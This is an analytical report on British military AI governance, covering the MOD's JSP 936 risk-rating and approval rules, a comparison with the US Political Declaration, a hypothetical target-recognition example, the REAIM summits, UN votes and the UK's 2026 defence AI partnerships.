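The organisation itself can approve a project with a minor or moderate rating, and may delegate the decision. A major rating sends the project to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister, decides on severe and critical cases. AI that produces "kinetic effects", in practice weapons, gets special attention, but it goes to the second permanent secretary or a minister only if its risk is rated severe or critical. Much therefore depends on whether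 the safeguards work, because an optimistic assessment of them lowers both the rating and the seniority of the person who checks it.

**Documents and tests.** Before a system enters use, the team must:

- take legal advice and identify everyone the system may affect, including the targets of an attack;
- record where people exercise control and who is accountable in each setting;
- define the conditions in which the system should work, and set performance targets for them;
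- trace the origin of the data and keep separate sets for training, testing and independent verification;
- test the system across those conditions, at their edges and beyond them.

Monitoring continues once the system is in service, and updates require new tests. If a system starts to behave outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The rules partly meet an objection that Article 36 raised in 2022, when it asked for limits on how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may operate. Teams must now constrain a system's behaviour, and the MOD lists limits of place, time and function as ways to do so, but it does not require any particular one for weapons. It also does not list forbidden systems, because it says compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible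 to deliver ethically but thinks this unlikely if teams follow the process.

In a cover note, the MOD calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. War may add to the pressure on these teams. At the May 2024 meeting of the ethics panel, officials asked how to handle AI in urgent purchases for operations. The discussion included a warning that trading reliability for speed would be "questionable".

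### The Declaration and the British rules compared

The table compares the Declaration's measures with the British rules as of November 2024. The rules come from JSP 936, except for the weapons reviews under measure B, which the government described in its reply to the Lords.

| Measure | Matching UK rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Adopt and implement principles | All MOD AI projects must apply the five ethical principles | Full compliance is a goal, and teams may tailor requirements they cannot meet |
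| **B.** Lawful use and protection of civilians | Teams must take legal advice; military lawyers review new weapons under Article 36 | Teams must assess harm to civilians but need not consider how AI could protect them better |
| **C.** Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | The risk rating determines who approves a project | A weapon with a low residual rating may not reach the MOD's most senior officials |
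| **D.** Less unintended bias | Teams must check data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias | None in the wording |
| **E.** Appropriate care by personnel | Named people answer for each part of the work; staff need training or supervision until competent | The MOD had set no competency profiles for AI roles |
| **F.** Methods that defence staff can follow and audit | Teams must record where data came from; annual statements need auditable evidence | Much of the design documentation is only recommended |
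| **G.** Training against automation bias | Staff must have appropriate training, which should teach them how far to trust a system | The MOD does not name automation bias |
| **H.** Explicit, well-defined uses | Teams must define the operating context and explain it to operators | None in the wording |
| **I.** Testing throughout a system's life | Teams must test before use and after updates, and monitor performance | The rules do not require published results |
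| **J.** Safeguards against failure | Teams must limit a system's behaviour and withdraw it if it becomes unacceptable | No general requirement for an off switch, which the Declaration offers only as an example |

On paper, the British rules match most of the Declaration and are usually more exact, because they name an official or prescribe a test where the Declaration uses the word "appropriate". They fall short most clearly in publicity. Endorsing states promise to release appropriate information about implementation, but the annual assurance statements go to a civil servant, and JSP 936 does not require anyone to publish them. The second part of the rules, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is also not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the MOD's research laboratory. Outsiders can therefore see which approver each rating requires,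 but not how a team decides the rating.

The close match does not show that the Declaration shaped the rules. The MOD mentions neither the Declaration nor REAIM in JSP 936, and presents the rules as a way to implement its own 2022 principles. It describes those principles as closely aligned with NATO's, which the American drafters also drew on, so a common source probably explains much of the resemblance.

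### A hypothetical example: a target-recognition aid

Suppose the Army wants software to scan drone video and flag possible tanks. An operator looks at each alert, and a commander decides whether to attack. The system, numbers and ratings in this example are invented.

The Declaration's measures would require the Army to define this use, test the software for it and train the operators. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and this is one because a false alert may lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle. The Declaration does not specify which officials should do this or how well the software must perform in testing.

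JSP 936 clearly covers the software. The team informs the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer, takes legal advice and lists the people an error could hurt, such as farmers driving tractors. It defines the operating context as open country in daylight. Lawyers also have to decide whether an aid that does not fire weapons is a "means of warfare" that needs a weapons review.

In testing, the software detects 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. If the drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks, the software will flag 19 tanks and about 20 other vehicles, so about half of its alerts will be wrong. Operators need to know this, because anyone who thinks a 95 per cent detection rate means that 95 per cent of alerts are correct will check them too lightly.

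The team first rates the ethical risk as severe, which would send the project to the second permanent secretary. It then adds a second human check and a rule that another sensor must confirm every alert, and rates the remaining risk as moderate. The Army can now approve the project itself. If the safeguards work, this is a sensible use of senior officials' time. But if tired operators approve alerts without checking them properly, the risk is still severe and nobody outside the Army has had to approve the project. The Declaration lets each state judge for itself what counts as appropriate senior oversight, so it would not settle whether the Army's approval is enough.

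A year later the Army wants to use the software over a city, where the drone films 10,000 vehicles, again including 20 tanks. Even if its accuracy is unchanged, the software would flag 19 tanks and about 200 other vehicles, so more than nine in ten alerts would be false. JSP 936 requires the team to re-examine human control and accountability for the new setting, and to test the software there. The Declaration also suggests new testing, because it ties testing to a system's defined uses. Neither document sets a rate of false alerts above which the Army could not use the software.

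## The A Coruña summit and new defence partnerships, 2025 to December 2026

On 24 December 2024, a month after the MOD published JSP 936, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. Until then, only smaller groups of states outside the UN had discussed the subject, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, led the resolution. Under it, every government could send its views to the Secretary-General, and the UK did so in 2025.

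### What the UK told the UN

The UK government's paper, *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges to international peace*, is unusually frank about the risks. Countries rushing for an advantage might use AI in ways that are "unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds". An immature or fragile system might malfunction and cause an accident or an escalation. Enemies might poison a system's data or tamper with its hardware before delivery, and operators might trust its output without understanding its flaws. The government also expected AI to leave commanders much less time to decide and to make an adversary's intentions harder to read.

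It also described possible benefits. Better surveillance might help planners spare civilians, and AI might help monitors detect breaches of a ceasefire or arms-control agreement.

The government welcomed the progress made through the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration, which it said had increased understanding of the risks and how to address them. This praise was modest and did not credit either with changing British practice, for which the government cited its 2022 principles and JSP 936. It did mention the Declaration by name, unlike in its February 2024 reply to the Lords.

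The UK wanted further talks to focus on practical measures, including norms of behaviour, new channels of communication, greater openness to keep states from misreading each other, confidence-building measures, and arms control agreements "that reflect the impact of military AI". It also asked for "universally agreed terminology", even though it had refused a year earlier to define an autonomous weapon. It may have wanted shared terms only for discussion, but anyone drafting a treaty would start with them.

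### The Strategic Defence Review and the case against new law

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 put more weight on getting AI into service. Its recommendations on AI and autonomy were part of a plan to make the armed forces "ten times more lethal", which included £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to link sensors with weapons. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objected to the plan in *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military*.

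The reviewers also warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in developing autonomous systems. This could be read as a case for more diplomacy or for looser ethical limits. Hansard records that on 30 June a Labour MP quoted the line in the Commons and asked what specific measures the government was taking to prevent harm. Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, replied that the UK would keep to its legal obligations and its society's values, and was discussing responsible AI "through the UN and other processes". He named no specific measure, although he could have cited JSP 936.

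The review also came up at a Westminster roundtable hosted by Stop Killer Robots and a parliamentary human rights group. Its chair, the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours, said the UK had failed to engage fully with the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the UN's work in Britain, saw signs there of growing cross-party support for regulation and transparency. Given the hosts, the meeting is weak evidence of opinion in Parliament as a whole.

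In December 2025 the FCDO again argued against new law. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to start international talks on rules for AI in warfare comparable to the Geneva Conventions. Baroness Chapman of Darlington, an FCDO minister, answered that existing humanitarian law was "a robust and adaptable framework", and that talks should focus on norms of use and on measures to promote lawful design, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the UN submission's mention of arms control agreements, unless the government meant only that existing agreements should take account of AI. On either reading, British policy relied mainly on non-binding texts such as REAIM's.

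### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit was planned for the second half of 2025 but took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, the Pathways to Action, is meant to put the principles of the first two summits into practice. After seven introductory paragraphs, the endorsers "invite" states, companies, universities and others to take 21 steps, some quite specific.

The endorsers encourage each state to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate work across government and with other countries. They ask for audit trails throughout a system's life, with a way to report incidents and learn from them. They want doctrine and procurement to include testing requirements, and each system to be tied to the uses it has been tested for. They also say states should carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and give operators time to train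 on a system and become familiar with it before using it on operations. They mention artificial superintelligence as an advance that might outpace the methods for checking that military systems are reliable.

The Pathways go further than the Political Declaration by including a focal point and incident reporting, neither of which is among the Declaration's ten measures. But states need only "consider" risk assessments and "promote" testing. The Pathways do not specify who must receive incident reports, so a defence ministry could choose not to share any of them.

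The UK could endorse most of this without changing its policy. JSP 936 already required testing before use and after updates. The UK's standard for human control is close to that of the Pathways, under which the degree of human involvement depends on the context, the function and the risks. The second permanent secretary at the MOD already oversaw AI ethics and might serve as the focal point with little change to the role, although coordinating the whole government would be a larger job.

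### Who endorsed the Pathways and who stayed out

Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit had endorsed the text when the summit closed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the number as 40 by 26 February. The list in *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 states by July, including the UK, compared with 61 supporters for the Blueprint for Action in 2024.

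The Pathways was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. China had already stayed out of the Blueprint, so only the American position had changed. France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine joined the UK in endorsing the Pathways. Spain's list also includes Finland and Norway, but not Poland or the three Baltic states, though all six border Russia.

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. RSIS mentioned fears in the weeks before the summit that Washington might annex Greenland, and thought the process had lost momentum because of the long delay. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing the text's more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments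 see the need for restrictions but do not want to be bound by them while their adversaries are not.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has established how much each one mattered. Afina's is the most worrying for REAIM, because if adding an incident-reporting mechanism to a voluntary text is enough to deter governments, later summits are likely to lose more supporters as they become more practical. RSIS rejected some observers' claim that the new UN talks had drawn states away, because the same two countries were behind both efforts.

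The Pathways also omit three of the five main recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government set up at the first summit. The three are a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The FCDO took part in or supported the commission's work, according to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), but that does not mean the UK agreed with its recommendations.

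A forum and a network may have been left out because they cost money. The nuclear omission is more striking, because the Blueprint's endorsers had accepted a non-binding passage on the subject only 17 months earlier. RSIS attributed the omission to the reluctance of nuclear-armed states to accept conditions on their arsenals. Spain lists three such states, the UK, France and Pakistan, as endorsers. A vote in New York two months before the summit supports RSIS's explanation.

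### British votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over those systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The UK voted against, alongside the United States, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

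The vote does not break the UK's 2022 pledge of human political control, which it had repeated to the UN that same year, because the resolution also covers systems used for warning, advice and passing on orders. But the Blueprint, which the UK had endorsed in Seoul, also extended human control to actions "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, so the resolution's breadth cannot fully explain the British vote. A likelier explanation seems to be that the UK will accept such language in a text it chooses to endorse, but not as a demand from the General Assembly.

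On other uses of military AI, the UK voted with the majority and the United States did not.

| Resolution | Subject | For, against, abstaining | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | Military AI in general | 165–2–6 in committee | Supported | For |
| 80/58 (2025) | Military AI in general, with talks in Geneva | 167–5–5 | For | Against |
| 80/23 (2025) | AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | Against | Against |

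Only Russia and North Korea opposed the first of these UN resolutions on military AI in committee, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States joined them in opposing the next one, resolution 80/58. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation said it might lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution set up only three days of informal talks, which were held in Geneva in June 2026. They ranged from basic terminology to next steps, but had produced no specific points of agreement by early July.

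The UK and the United States also disagreed over autonomous weapons. On the same day in December 2025, the UK voted for a resolution urging the LAWS expert group to complete its draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the United States voted against it. A proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start those negotiations failed at the weapons convention's conference in November 2026. The UK did not sponsor the proposal, and neither ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) nor Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) gives the British position.

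### The Political Declaration under the Trump administration

The Trump administration has not disowned the Political Declaration. The US government's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 79/239 “Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications”*, lists the Declaration among American achievements and describes it as a forum for practical discussion between governments. It says 58 states had endorsed the Declaration as of March 2025, which appears to be the latest figure the US government has published. The number had been 54 a year earlier, so recruitment had slowed well before any change of policy could have affected it.

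The administration used the Declaration partly as an argument against going further. It said that a new regulatory process at the UN would be "inappropriate", dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan, and promised to resist restrictions that held back legitimate innovation. The argument would be stronger if the forum were still meeting. All efforts to advance the Declaration paused when the administration changed at the start of 2025, according to Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*. The endorsing states had planned a second plenary for that year, but Harjani counts only one in all. (Harjani dates it to November 2024, but accounts from the time place it in March.)

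The US appears to have made no public statement withdrawing the Declaration or reviving its three working groups. The Declaration is therefore dormant but still in force, as far as a political commitment can be. Each state committed individually to carry out the ten measures and release appropriate information about them, so the UK's commitments still stand even though the US has stopped calling meetings. The UK also promised to continue discussing military AI with the other endorsers, which is harder without a host.

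Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, and its envoy has said that the meeting will focus on turning commitments into practical action (Kenya's Ministry of Defence, *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027*, 2026). Harjani would prefer that it not aim mainly for another outcome document. One alternative is to set up working groups, an idea from the Declaration, to write guidelines on particular problems. The UK could contribute because it has already written rules on many of these problems. The summits also risk duplicating the growing UN processes. The director of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said at A Coruña that REAIM had reached an "inflection point", and UNIDIR (2026) called for coherence between the two.

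### The partnerships with Ukraine and the United States

While the diplomacy slowed, British spending and cooperation on military AI grew. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the 2026 Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. That autumn the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was promoting two partnerships.

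Burnham signed the first, with Ukraine, on 24 August. It made the UK the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, whose battlefield data the UK can use to train its own military systems. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the two leaders refer to the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive application of Defence AI". The words "safe" and "responsible" appear only in the preamble. In the operative part, the leaders promise "proportionate governance" and "joint assurance", meaning work to check that systems perform as they should. The safeguards they mention concern data, intellectual property and export controls.

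The text does not mention REAIM, the Political Declaration, international humanitarian law or human control. It is a short statement of intent, and the leaders promised more detailed arrangements within months, so the omission does not mean that British or Ukrainian forces may ignore any of these. But both countries had endorsed the Pathways to Action that year and agreed in it to make their defence industries more aware of the REAIM texts. The British-Ukrainian agreement was an obvious place to start, because it brings companies from both countries together to build military AI.

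On 22 September Burnham announced that work had begun on a second partnership, with the United States. The MOD's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is to work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office on "trusted, interoperable capabilities", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office also celebrated the firing of a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine built in Plymouth. It was the first time either country had fired one from an uncrewed underwater vessel.

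Burnham's office wrote of using AI "responsibly" and for good, but its description of the partnership mentions neither REAIM nor the Political Declaration. Omitting the Declaration is more surprising, because the United States had rejected the latest REAIM text, whereas the Declaration was a US initiative that both governments had endorsed. They could have used its existing list of measures for testing, training and oversight without diplomatic friction. Burnham also used the trip to call for global rules on AI through the G20, which the UK will host in 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *'Rise to this moment'* that President Trump rejects such rules.

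### Speed and safeguards

Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, made the government's case for moving fast in a speech in Washington in October 2026. His main evidence was Ukraine, where a $650 drone can destroy a $4 million tank and power belongs to whoever can innovate fastest and produce at scale. The UK therefore aims to cut the time from concept to contract from six years to two for new equipment, and from three years to one for adapting existing equipment. He cited as a model the RAVEN missile system, which industry delivered in four months from a two-sentence requirement (*UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026)).

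The military argument is serious, because if an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a system that arrives six years later offers no protection, however well documented it is. RAVEN shows that the MOD can buy a missile system quickly, but buying AI is a somewhat different problem. AI can change its behaviour after delivery, depends on rights to the data and models behind it, and needs specialists to evaluate it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from the think tank where Streeting spoke, warns that faster buying does not by itself address these issues. A two-sentence requirement also falls well short of the explicit, well-defined uses that the Declaration calls for, unless somebody supplies the detail before testing begins.

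Cole and Wilkinson published their criticism the day before a report of Streeting's speech appeared. They accept that the UK should build up its military AI, and see ways to do so responsibly. But they argue that rapid investment may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver unless the government helps to shape international rules and adds safeguards, including mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. They also worry about reliance on American technology. Some people in Westminster fear a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable systems British forces depend on.

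Their examples come from other countries' wars. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented deaths of that kind in the war. In Iran, an American strike hit a school after an algorithm had reportedly picked the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people checking it failed to notice. The Iranian case is a bigger problem for British policy because a human was involved. "Context-appropriate human involvement" would have been little help without current data and enough time to check the target.

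The MOD's JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory on paper. The MOD has a weaker answer on transparency, because the rules do not require anyone to publish the annual assurance statements. Faster procurement makes those statements more valuable, because project teams have less time to find mistakes before a system reaches the troops.
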